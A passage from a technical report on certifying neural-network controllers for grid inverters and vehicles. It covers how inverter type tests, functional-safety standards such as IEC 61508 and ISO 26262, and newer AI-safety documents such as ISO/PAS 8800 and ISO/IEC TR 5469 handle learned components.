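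The volt-var test also removes the feedback between the inverter and the grid. Ramasubramanian and colleagues call a response "open loop" when the inverter's power does not affect the voltage. On a real feeder, reactive power changes the voltage, which in turn changes the reactive power, and too steep a response can make both oscillate. EPRI found oscillation very unlikely with the default curve, but possible on weak grids with steep curves and fast responses. An engineer can read the steepness of an ordinary curve from its settings, but a neural network's response may be much steeper in a narrow range between two test voltages. The network could then pass every open-loop test and still oscillate once installed.

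Tests of islanding detection have a similar gap. The laboratory normally uses a load bank, a set of adjustable electrical loads, to represent the houses on an isolated section of the grid. When EPRI tested five inverters with motors as the load, some took significantly longer to shut down than they had with the load bank. A detector trained on simulated load banks might therefore do well in the certification test but badly on a street with many air conditioners. EPRI also points out that laboratories certify inverters one at a time, and that some unusual situations are outside both IEEE 1547 and UL's tests. EPRI runs its own tests of these situations.

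### Safety software, new versions and retraining

Some of an inverter's software performs safety functions, such as detecting an island or disconnecting at high voltage. Intertek writes in its *Standards Update Notice* (2025) on the latest revision of UL 1741 that the standard "contains Functional Safety requirements". UL 1998 and UL 60730-1 are two established standards for examining safety software in electrical products. UL 1998 requires the manufacturer to analyse the risks that the software could cause, design measures against them, test those measures and control later changes. UL 60730-1 sorts software into classes by the harm a fault could do, and requires checks in the higher classes for faults such as corrupted memory or a stopped clock.

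These methods work best when the main dangers are a mistake in a written program and a processor that fails to run it properly. A memory check can confirm that a network's weights are the ones the manufacturer installed, but not that they produce the right response. Reading the code doesn't show this either, because the code contains only multiplications and additions. This is another reason to keep the trip and islanding functions in conventional code.

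Certificates apply to particular software versions. A UL certificate for a family of home inverters from the German manufacturer SMA is valid for version 2.34.6.R of the control application, and an earlier one is valid for version 2.24.4.R. A certification document for SolarEdge inverters also records a checksum, a number calculated from the firmware file that almost always changes if the file does. The California Energy Commission's *Inverter Listing Request Instructions* (2022) require the laboratory to specify the firmware versions it tested for grid-support functions.

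There are good reasons to be this strict. In *Validating the Test Procedures*, engineers from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) improved the grid-support functions of an inverter built in 2014 by installing new firmware, which changed how it behaved on the grid without any change to its hardware.

A certificate that lists software versions does not cover an inverter with a new version until the laboratory adds that version. The laboratory normally judges how much testing to repeat from the manufacturer's description of the change. If engineers changed only the display menu, they can show that the voltage-control code is unchanged, and the laboratory may accept the earlier results.

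A manufacturer that retrains a network cannot make this argument, because the response may have changed at any voltage. The reasonable course is to repeat all the tests of every function the network influences. For a network that controls the inverter's current, this means most of the grid tests in Supplement SB. At the costs Louie and colleagues report, a manufacturer could afford these tests for an occasional major release, but hardly for monthly retraining.

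The certificate should identify the file of weights as strictly as it identifies the program, even if the manufacturer stores the weights separately and treats them as settings to keep the firmware version the same. A weight has no defined meaning or permitted range, unlike a volt-var setting, which has both and which the laboratory has tested.

Learning after installation undermines the type test, because two inverters that leave the factory identical may behave differently after a summer at different sites. A laboratory could test Dong and Cui's self-adjusting gain at both bounds and at several values between them, but it has no comparable way to test a neural network whose weights can all change.

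An inverter needs a new review when the standard changes, even if the inverter itself has not. Intertek will withdraw reports that are not updated to the April 2025 revision of UL 1741 by the deadline of 22 October 2027. A manufacturer can also have a product evaluated for only some of the grid functions, but the inverter must then carry a permanent notice that it may need external protection equipment. Partial evaluation could suit a pilot project with a learned controller, but few homeowners would want to pay for the extra equipment.

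### A distilled network on a laboratory inverter

*Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* compresses its controller by distillation, fitting smaller networks to copy the recorded actions of a large network trained in simulation. Because most of the recording showed steady operation, the paper gives ten times the weight to moments when the voltage error was changing quickly.

The large network has 13,442 adjustable numbers and the smallest copy has 487. By the researchers' calculation, the large one would need 33 microseconds per decision on a common inverter processor, and the smallest 1.1, out of the 100 microseconds available in each control cycle. They then ran two copies on a laboratory control computer connected to a real three-phase inverter, and compared them with a conventional controller based on proportional-integral (PI) loops and with predictive control, which simulates possible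 actions before choosing one. These are the results after the load resistance dropped from 200 to 50 ohms:

| Controller | Time per control cycle (microseconds) | Current distortion | Steady voltage error | Imbalance between phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional PI | 2.85 | 5.41% | 0.19% | 0.29% |
| Predictive | 12.09 | 4.04% | 0.54% | 0.81% |
| Network with 2,687 numbers | 1.22 | 3.26% | 0.39% | 0.58% |
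| Network with 487 numbers | 1.21 | 3.38% | 0.44% | 0.66% |

The small networks produced the cleanest current and were the fastest, so computing time is no longer a strong objection to neural control of an inverter. However, the conventional controller held the voltage about twice as accurately and kept the phases better balanced.

The experiment was far from a conformity test. The inverter ran without a grid and created the voltage for its load itself, so the experiment could not have shown volt-var response, ride-through or islanding detection. The researchers reported no tests under IEEE 1547.1. They measured harmonic distortion, but only in two load changes. They checked the effect of ageing components only in simulation, with one filter value 20% too high and another 20% too low.

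Distillation also creates a new controller, so the laboratory would have to test the copy that the manufacturer installs. In one simulated test, the large network had a steady voltage error of 0.05 volts and the smallest copy had an error of 0.49 volts. Training penalised excessive current but did not guarantee that the controller would avoid it, so a product would need separate overcurrent protection.

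### The revision of the test procedures

On 4 June 2026, IEEE approved a project to revise IEEE 1547.1. The new edition will replace the 2020 edition. The project's public page, IEEE's *Standard Conformance Test Procedures for Equipment Interconnecting Distributed Energy Resources*, also lists a separate amendment in progress. The draft was not public in May 2026, when QualityLogic told manufacturers to expect clarifications and some added or removed rounds of testing, but no major change to control systems. A manufacturer planning a learned controller can therefore expect much the same tests, and will have to agree on any additional ones with the laboratory or the utility.

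## What functional-safety standards require, and where learned components do not fit

Functional safety is freedom from unacceptable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical or electronic systems. IEC 61508 covers it for industrial and energy equipment, and ISO 26262 adapts those rules to road vehicles. An inverter usually has to meet only its product standards, such as UL 1741, but other energy equipment may need a safety function developed under IEC 61508, such as one that shuts down an overheating battery.

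Before the 1980s, engineers built shutdown systems from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that software was fit for safety. The university lecture notes *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) list their objections: software was less transparent than wiring, harder to verify, easier to change, and able to hide a fault for a long time. IEC 61508, first published in 1998 (current edition 2010), addressed these objections with rules for developing programmable safety systems. ISO 26262 followed in 2011 (current edition 2018). Learned controllers have most of their difficulties with the software requirements, in Part 3 of IEC 61508 and Part 6 of ISO 26262.

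### From a hazard to an assessed product

Both standards begin with a hazard analysis. A team of specialists defines the equipment, lists what could go wrong, and estimates how often each event would happen and how much harm it would do. If the risk is too high, the team adds a safety function and gives it an integrity level.

Suppose a battery's normal controls would let it overheat once a year, and the owner can accept a fire at most once in 200 years. The shutdown function may then fail at most once in 200 times it has to act, a failure probability of 0.005, which is in the range for SIL 2.

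The integrity level applies to the safety function, not the whole controller. A learned controller that decides when to charge the battery may need no integrity level if a separate function handles overheating. In braking, safety depends on the control function itself, so that function falls within the standard.

Next, the team writes safety requirements, which differ from the ordinary requirements that describe what the product is for. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an example from automated driving. An ordinary requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane before a turn. The corresponding safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

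In the V-model, developers refine each safety requirement into an architecture, then into module designs, and finally into code, checking each step against the one before. They then test in the opposite order, from single modules up to the complete system. At the end, they should be able to trace every safety requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it.

The integrity level determines how strict this work must be. IEC 61508-3 has tables that rate techniques for each SIL. A developer who omits a "highly recommended" technique has to explain why, and one who uses a "not recommended" technique should justify it. For example, automated checks of the riskier parts of a programming language have no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but are highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. ISO 26262 has similar tables for ASIL A to D.

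Finally, independent assessors read a sample of the main documents, such as the hazard analysis and the requirements, interview the people involved, and judge whether the methods suited the integrity level. Under IEC 61508, the assessor is often an outside company, such as one of the German TÜV organisations. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 requires an assessor from outside the responsible department, who may work for the same manufacturer.

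### The integrity level of unintended full braking

ISO 26262 derives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from three ratings for each combination of malfunction and driving situation. Severity ranges from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure ranges from E0 to E4 and describes how common the situation is. E4 can mean that it occurs during more than 10% of driving time. Controllability ranges from C0 to C3 and describes how well the people involved can avoid the harm. C3 means that fewer than 90% of them would avoid it.

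An emergency-braking system might brake fully on a motorway with nothing ahead. A car close behind may hit the braking car at a high relative speed, so the severity is S3. Many cars spend over a tenth of their driving time in such traffic, so the exposure is E4. The driver behind has very little time to react, and the driver of the braking car may not manage to cancel the braking, so the controllability is C3.

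The standard has a table for combining the ratings, but adding the three digits gives the same answer. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Here 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D. The result changes with the assumptions:

| Unintended braking | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking, motorway, car close behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
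| The same, but traffic this close is rarer (1% to 10% of driving time) | S3 | E3 | C3 | ASIL C |
| The same as the first, but 90% to 99% of drivers can avoid the crash | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
| Braking limited so that a collision causes only light injuries | S1 | E4 | C3 | ASIL B |

These ratings are judgements, and two competent teams may disagree by a level. The last row shows why a manufacturer might limit how much the system can slow the vehicle on its own. Failing to brake for a real pedestrian is a separate malfunction with its own rating. Raising the network's confidence threshold for reporting an obstacle reduces unnecessary braking but also makes it miss more pedestrians.

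The integrity level does not depend on whether the component is learned. Manufacturers often give the parts of a braking system different levels. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes cars that combine ASIL D braking with ASIL B perception. Such a combination depends on the rules for dividing an integrity level between components.

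### What the failure rates apply to

For safety functions that act continuously or more than about once a year, IEC 61508 sets a range of dangerous failures per hour for each SIL. ISO 26262 sets a comparable limit for ASIL D hardware.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure on average every |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years of continuous operation |
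| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |
| ASIL D (hardware) | below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

The ASIL D limit seems less extreme for a fleet than for one car. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours, so about four of them would have such a failure every year even at this limit.

These numbers cover random hardware failures, such as a broken sensor or a memory chip damaged by radiation. Engineers know roughly how often such parts fail and can calculate a rate for the whole circuit. Software does not wear out, but a programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Khlaaf quotes the definition in ISO 26262, under which only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar can remove the cause of such a failure. The standards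 therefore set no failure rate for software and judge it mainly by how rigorously the manufacturer developed it.

A manufacturer therefore cannot simply compare a network's error rate with the table. Suppose a camera network examines 30 images a second and is right about 99.99% of them. It makes 108,000 decisions an hour and gets about 11 wrong. Most of these errors will be harmless, since the car can wait for several detections in a row before it brakes. But consecutive images look alike, so the errors may also come in a row. IEC 61508-3 lists statistical testing among its techniques, but a good result does not exempt the developer from the rest of the standard's tables.

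A detection error may not count as a malfunction. If the network misses a pedestrian while the camera, the processor and the program all work as designed, the cause is a limit of the design. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

### Specifications, code coverage and reviews

The V-model assumes that developers can completely specify what each component must do. In the braking example, they can refine "do not brake fully unless a collision is imminent" into "report a pedestrian only if there is one". The refinement stops there because the next step would require defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

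A training set does not fill this gap. It covers only its own examples, whereas a specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*). A training set may also contain few of the dangerous cases, since these are rare on the road. Developers can still write partial specifications, such as a rule that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, which would let them reject some false detections.

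Safety requirements are also harder to write for reinforcement learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, observe that it is hard to say whether a single action in a single situation is safe, so the requirements have to describe sequences of actions. For example, gentle braking may be safe or unsafe depending on what the controller does over the next two seconds.

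Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests have run, is also a much weaker measure of testing for a neural network. A conventional volt-var program has five branches: one for the deadband, one for each slope and one for each flat end. To run every branch, a tester has to try at least five voltages, one in each part of the curve. A neural network that does the same job consists of a short loop of multiplications and additions. Testing a single voltage runs practically every line, so the tester can report nearly 100% coverage without checking the rest of the curve.

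Reviews of learned components fail because reviewers cannot interpret the weights. If they could, their reviews would be useful even without a specification, because they know what a pedestrian looks like and could notice bad logic. Retraining may also produce very different weights even when the behaviour is similar, and little of an earlier review would then carry over.

All this assumes that the network is one component among many. When a single network turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands, there are no separate modules to specify and test. Such an end-to-end design also conflicts with the architecture rules in ISO 26262, which call for small components with clear functions.

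### How many of the required techniques carry over

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reviewed each software technique in the standard's 2011 edition. They counted 75, of which 34 apply to individual software units and the rest to the architecture. They assessed the 34 on the assumption that engineers would use machine learning only within units and connect the units with ordinary code.

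About 40% of the 34 techniques (roughly 14) did not apply to a learned component at all. For example, the rule against using the same variable name twice has no meaning for a table of weights. Others worked unchanged, mostly tests that treat the component as a black box, such as trying values at the edges of the permitted range. A third group needed adapting, including the walk-through, in which colleagues go through a program together. Many of the highly recommended techniques that worked unchanged were for the lower ASILs, so they helped less with a function such as braking.

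The result depended partly on how the standard was written. Its techniques assume languages such as C and would also fit poorly with some mature styles of conventional programming. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique, such as making the design clear to a reader, and let developers choose how to achieve it. They also recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning.

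A year later, Salay and Czarnecki separated the two main obstacles. They used a longer list of 83 methods and gave highly recommended ones twice the weight of recommended ones. These are the shares of the methods that remained usable, averaged over the four ASILs:

| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
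| A specification, but people cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A network trained to reproduce a volt-var curve is in the second situation. The curve is its specification, so nearly all the tests still work. A pedestrian detector has both problems, and the table gives no figure for that case. Both analyses predate the 2018 edition, so they are best read as an early measure of the mismatch.

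### What IEC 61508-3 says about artificial intelligence

The 2010 edition's table of techniques for software architecture includes a row called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The technique is rated neutral at SIL 1, as Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) report in *AI at work*, and "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. The row covers programs that predict and correct faults in a running system, and Part 7 of the standard describes artificial intelligence as a very efficient way of doing this, according to Becker and colleagues. People sometimes cite the row as a ban on neural networks, but "not recommended" is not a prohibition, and the row does not mention networks that brake a car or regulate a voltage.

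Lundteigen nevertheless writes that the 2010 edition does not permit artificial intelligence. Another table supports this better. It lists the properties that good software development should produce, including a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. Lundteigen explains why each is hard to show for a trained system, whose specification is only implicit in its data. These general requirements would therefore remain an obstacle even if the committee deleted the row on artificial intelligence.

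The railway software standard lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as a technique, but neither recommends it nor advises against it for the least critical software. According to iTeh's *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment will add examples of uses that are not safety-critical.

### Whether a frozen network is ordinary code

There is a serious argument that learned components need no special treatment. Once the manufacturer freezes the weights, a network is a fixed program. On the same hardware, it can be made to always give the same output for the same input. It usually has few branches and takes almost the same time for every input, so its timing is easier to analyse than that of many conventional programs.

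*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, a 2019 literature review, found that the main testing and verification activities in IEC 61508-3 remain valid for neural networks. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 goes through the standard's technique tables row by row. Its Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), marks most rows as applicable to AI. According to this edition, coding rules apply normally to the program that runs the network but are very difficult to apply to the trained model.

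The argument works for a small volt-var network. If its response has at most 20 corners, an engineer can calculate all of them from the weights. Both the response and the required curve are straight between corners, so the largest difference between them must be at a corner of either one or at an end of the voltage range. Checking about 26 points therefore covers every voltage in the range, and most conventional programs cannot be checked that completely.

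For the camera network, determinism guarantees only that an image that causes a mistake in one car will cause the same mistake in every car with the software. That is not enough, because the next image will differ in thousands of pixels and no specification gives the right answer for it. The literature review found methods for several of the properties that IEC 61508 requires, but none for completeness. The row-by-row analysis in TR 5469 covers only AI that can already meet existing standards, and TR 5469 puts a camera-based driving network in a different class, which needs additional methods.

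The deciding factors are whether the task has a complete specification and a small enough input, and a frozen network's task may have neither. A network that keeps learning does not even have the advantage of being fixed. TR 5469 treats changing weights in service as a form of dynamic reconfiguration, which IEC 61508-3 also does not recommend above SIL 1.

The objections to programmable controllers in the 1980s sound much like those against neural networks today, and they were overcome, which gives some support to optimists. But the methods that overcame them depended on people being able to read the program and compare it with a specification. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, still described verifying machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications as an open question.

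### The next editions

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition of IEC 61508. National committees voted on a draft of Part 3 between February and May 2025, and voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-3 ED3*.

The catalogue lists ten significant changes to Part 3, and none of them mentions artificial intelligence. They include new requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something else, and for software development tools. One change gives "data driven systems" an annex of their own. In the 2010 edition, that term means conventional programs that engineers adapt to a site with configuration data, not machine learning. The new edition also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function needs and the "systematic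 capability" of a component, which grades the confidence that its development kept out design faults and is where a trained network has most trouble.

ISO 26262 is further behind, but its third edition will adapt the software requirements in Part 6 to machine learning, according to UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), which gives 2027 as the earliest publication date. DIN's *Road vehicles* lists the new Part 6 as a working draft and dates the start of the project to October 2024. The draft still has to go through committee and national votes, so 2027 looks optimistic. In the meantime, car makers can use ISO/PAS 8800, a separate specification for AI in road vehicles.

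## What the newer standards for AI in safety functions add

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so it does not deal with a braking network that works as designed but misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle. Its companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses this kind of danger. It applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret the car's surroundings, from driver assistance to full automation. It excludes older functions with well-established tests, such as airbags and stability control.

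The standard's term for such a weakness is a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody listed, or in performance, such as a camera whose range is too short. It becomes dangerous only when a triggering condition activates it. In an example from ISO (2022), an emergency-braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for the vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's limited accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, perhaps low sun behind it. Foreseeable misuse, such as switching on a motorway function in a city, can also be a triggering condition.

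### Known and unknown scenarios

Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they know of them and whether the function behaves hazardously in them. For emergency braking, the four groups might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car follows another in clear weather and brakes only when it should | Low sun makes a certain type of sign look like a vehicle |
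| Unknown | A strange reflection that nobody has considered, which the network ignores | A strange reflection that nobody has considered, which makes the car brake fully |

Known hazardous scenarios are easier to handle because developers can improve the network, restrict the function (for example by switching it off in heavy fog) or hand control to the driver, and then retest. They cannot write tests for scenarios nobody has thought of, so they search for unknown hazardous scenarios, which ISO labels Area 3, through long road trials and varied simulation. Each scenario they find joins the known ones. They can never show that none remain, so they estimate the remaining risk and keep looking after the car is on sale. Learned perception makes the search harder, because engineers cannot tell from the weights which images will confuse the network.

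Developers compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion. One of ISO's examples is a limit of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. Another compares an unwanted steering correction by a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers already cope with. Developers then test against the criterion using a validation target, such as Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. The standard leaves the values of X and Y to the developer.

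### ISO/PAS 8800, step by step

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among countries than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It also covers some learned controllers that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance.

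The work starts after the vehicle team does the hazard analysis under the older standards. That team sets the safety requirements for the AI system. The developers then define the input space, meaning both the outside conditions and the form of the data, such as image size. They refine the requirements and trace each one to a vehicle-level requirement or a possible cause of failure. If the AI can meet a requirement only in part of the input space, they must report this to the vehicle team.

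During design, the next step, developers have to justify their choice of AI technology and add measures that reduce the effect of its errors, such as a second sensor. They also compare the computers used for training with the processor in the car, since a difference could change the results.

The newer standards set separate requirements for data. Developers analyse which gaps in a dataset could make the system violate a safety requirement, and specify how to prevent those gaps. This partly solves the problem that a training set is not a specification. A reviewer who cannot interpret the weights can still check whether the data includes enough examples of pedestrians at night.

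For verification, developers test the AI component alone and then the integrated system, and each component test needs a pass or fail criterion. They also confirm that the system meets its requirements inside the vehicle. The results support an assurance argument, which resembles a safety case but covers only the AI system. Once cars are on the road, the manufacturer collects field data and periodically re-evaluates the argument. A retrained network needs new validation and approval before the manufacturer installs it.

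ISO writes that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for the process or product that would achieve an acceptably low remaining risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

### A learned stop-sign detector

BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example in January 2025. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a camera network that detects road signs for a self-driving car. The vehicle-level analysis first sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers then consider the frame rate, the car's top speed and its braking on poor roads, and arrive at requirements for the network:

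| Type | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Safety 1 | Detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres |
| Safety 2 | Report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames where none exists |
| Safety 3 | Place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Machine learning 1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Machine learning 2 | Keep to this in stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obscured signs and damaged signs |
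| Data 1 | Use images representative of the car's own camera |
| Data 2 | Include only signs found on UK roads |
| Data 3 | Draw each box around the whole sign, even if something hides part of it |
| Data 4 | Include equally many samples of each sign |
| Data 5 | Include every viable combination of the listed conditions |

These numbers are per frame, not per encounter with a sign. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false-detection rate means a false stop sign about every three seconds. Requiring three detections in a row would reduce this to about one false stop in nine hours of driving if the errors were independent, but errors in consecutive frames may be correlated.

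Mean average precision combines the three safety requirements into one score. It depends on precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real signs that the network finds), and counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true one enough. Hawkins notes that developers must show that the 0.90 threshold satisfies all three safety requirements. For example, a network that finds 90% of stop signs without any false detections, but never finds the other 10%, can score 0.90. It would pass the machine-learning requirement but fail the first safety requirement, which allows misses in only 5% of frames.

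The developers in the example started with about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 types of sign. They removed signs that do not exist in Britain, merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the many speed-limit images. The images were taken with a different camera model from the car's, but its performance was comparable and its resolution was the same.

Covering all the conditions was harder. The list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. The number is large even if only some are viable. One image per combination for each of the 43 signs would take about 74,000 images, more than the whole collection. The developers added synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and checked random samples of the AI-generated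 ones. Part of the evidence about bad weather therefore depends on how well another learned model imitates it.

The example's stated aim was a network that could see stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The developers trained many candidate networks and chose the one with the best trade-off between missed and false signs. People who had not worked on its development then assembled the verification data, including combinations that human drivers find difficult. The chosen network's score stayed above 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. However, the example contains no measurement of human drivers for comparison, and someone would have to convert 0.5 into a visibility in metres before the manufacturer could use it as an operating limit.

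The example covers one round of development and leaves out monitoring in service. Hawkins expects a real project to repeat the steps many times and sometimes to renegotiate the requirements with the vehicle team, for instance by limiting how much fog the car may operate in.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies to all industries. As a technical report, it gives guidance and sets no requirements. Its main contribution is an example scheme that combines where developers use AI with how well they can justify the technology. Bureau of Indian Standards gives these usage levels:

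| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make automatic decisions |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions, such as some diagnostic functions |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system, where the resulting function can make automatic decisions |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system, where the resulting function cannot make automatic decisions |
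| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it because of separation and control of its behaviour |

Level C includes AI that changes how often a safety function has to act. If a learned charging controller overheated the battery in the earlier example ten times a year instead of once, the same shutdown function would allow a fire about every 20 years instead of every 200.

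The technology class depends on the methods available. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI with existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the required safety properties. In Class III, developers cannot identify such methods. A single product may contain components from more than one class. For example, the software library that multiplies numbers can be Class I, while the trained network it runs is more likely to be Class II or III.

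| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards and a suitable set of additional requirements | No sufficient methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

The scheme also restricts the AI to learning during development at levels A1 to C, and permits learning during operation only at level D.

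For Class II, developers look at three stages: collecting data, training, and producing outputs. At each stage they list the properties they need, then choose methods and acceptance criteria for each one. For example, because it is hard to specify what a network should recognise, two people might label each image independently and a third might check a random 10%.

The boundary between Classes II and III is the weak point of the scheme. A developer can usually name some method for every property on the list, but naming methods does not prove that they reduce the risk enough. An assessor should therefore require evidence that a system belongs in Class II.

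### Where the inverter and the car belong

The report itself classifies a camera network in a car as A1 and Class II. It gives the same classification to a network that stops a warehouse robot when its cameras detect a safety violation. Applying the definitions to the other examples takes some judgement:

| Controller | Usage level | Technology class |
|---|---|---|
| Small network that follows a volt-var curve, with separate trip functions | C | I |
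| Camera network that triggers emergency braking | A1 | II |
| End-to-end driving network with an independent conventional braking system | C | II or III |
| End-to-end driving network without one | A1 | II or III |

The volt-var network is in Class I because an engineer can check its whole response. Putting the trip functions in separate code does not automatically move it to level D, since poor voltage control could push the voltage to the trip limits more often. Dong and Cui's inverter, which adjusts its gain in service, could affect the trip functions in the same way. At level C it would have to stop learning, and to reach level D its manufacturer would have to show that no gain within the fixed bounds could affect the trip functions.

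An independent braking system changes the driving network's usage level but does not remove the need to justify the network. A network that often drives too close to other cars will trigger the braking system more often, and the system could fail each time. If an assessor puts the network in Class III, the scheme provides no way to approve it at level A1 or level C.

### Successors and revisions

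A three-part series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to succeed TR 5469. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it in a joint working group, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*. The biggest change is that Part 1 will contain requirements. Developers will use Part 1 together with the functional-safety standard for their industry, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* explains. Part 2 will give guidance, including on how security threats can affect safety, and Part 3 will give examples. The series is still in draft, and the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

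ISO is also turning ISO/PAS 8800 into a series of full international standards. It first considered a multi-part PAS but abandoned that proposal in March 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October 2026 it registered two new projects. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology or application. Later parts can add detail for particular methods. Registration is an early stage, so the 2024 edition is likely to remain in use for several years. Work on a separate report about applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases began in June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

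### Automated driving as a whole

A self-driving car can be unsafe even if its sign detector is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers the complete system at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3 the car drives itself but a person must take over on request, and at Level 4 it needs no such person within its operating domain. The document excludes driver assistance that needs constant supervision.

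The document adds a layered safety case for the whole vehicle and requires the developer to define risk acceptance criteria before deriving safety requirements. It also covers matters outside the car's software, such as user training, instructions for emergency services and the organisation of a robotaxi company. Once the cars are in service, it calls for field monitoring, controlled changes and crash management. An annex applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

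ISO exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it published the document in April 2025, including the first robotaxis. On 1 December 2025, ISO registered a project to revise the document.

### Whether any document sets a pass mark

None of the four published documents gives a number that a learned component must reach.

| Document | What the developer produces | Where the numerical limit comes from |
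|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Evidence on known and unknown scenarios | The developer's acceptance criterion |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An assurance argument for the AI system | Requirements from the vehicle team |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Properties, methods and criteria for each stage | The developer's acceptance criteria |
| ISO/TS 5083 | A safety case for the driving system | The developer's risk acceptance criteria |

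The score of 0.90 applies only to the BSI example, and another manufacturer could choose a different score or measure. TR 5469 refers to general principles for setting limits, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, or being at least as safe overall as a comparable existing system. Developers still have to turn these principles into numbers.

A common threshold would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. A car with radar and a map of stop signs can tolerate a weaker camera network than a car that relies on the camera alone, and a slow shuttle has more time to react than a motorway car. But if the manufacturer chooses the measure, the threshold and the test data, it may settle on what its network can already achieve. To guard against this, an independent reviewer must be able to reject the reasoning behind the threshold, not only check the arithmetic. Methods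 for building and reviewing such reasoning include the American standard UL 4600 and AMLAS, a method from the University of York.

The inverter is easier to assess because a laboratory can pass or fail its volt-var response under IEEE 1547.1 without judging a safety argument.

### How well the documents fit a learned control policy

Most of the worked examples concern perception. Both examples in TR 5469 involve networks that interpret images, and the automotive one explicitly excludes planning and actuation. ISO/PAS 8800 allows any AI method, but its detailed section on deriving requirements covers supervised learning, in which the training data contains the right answers. ISO 21448 does have clauses on finding weaknesses in planning algorithms and on verifying them.

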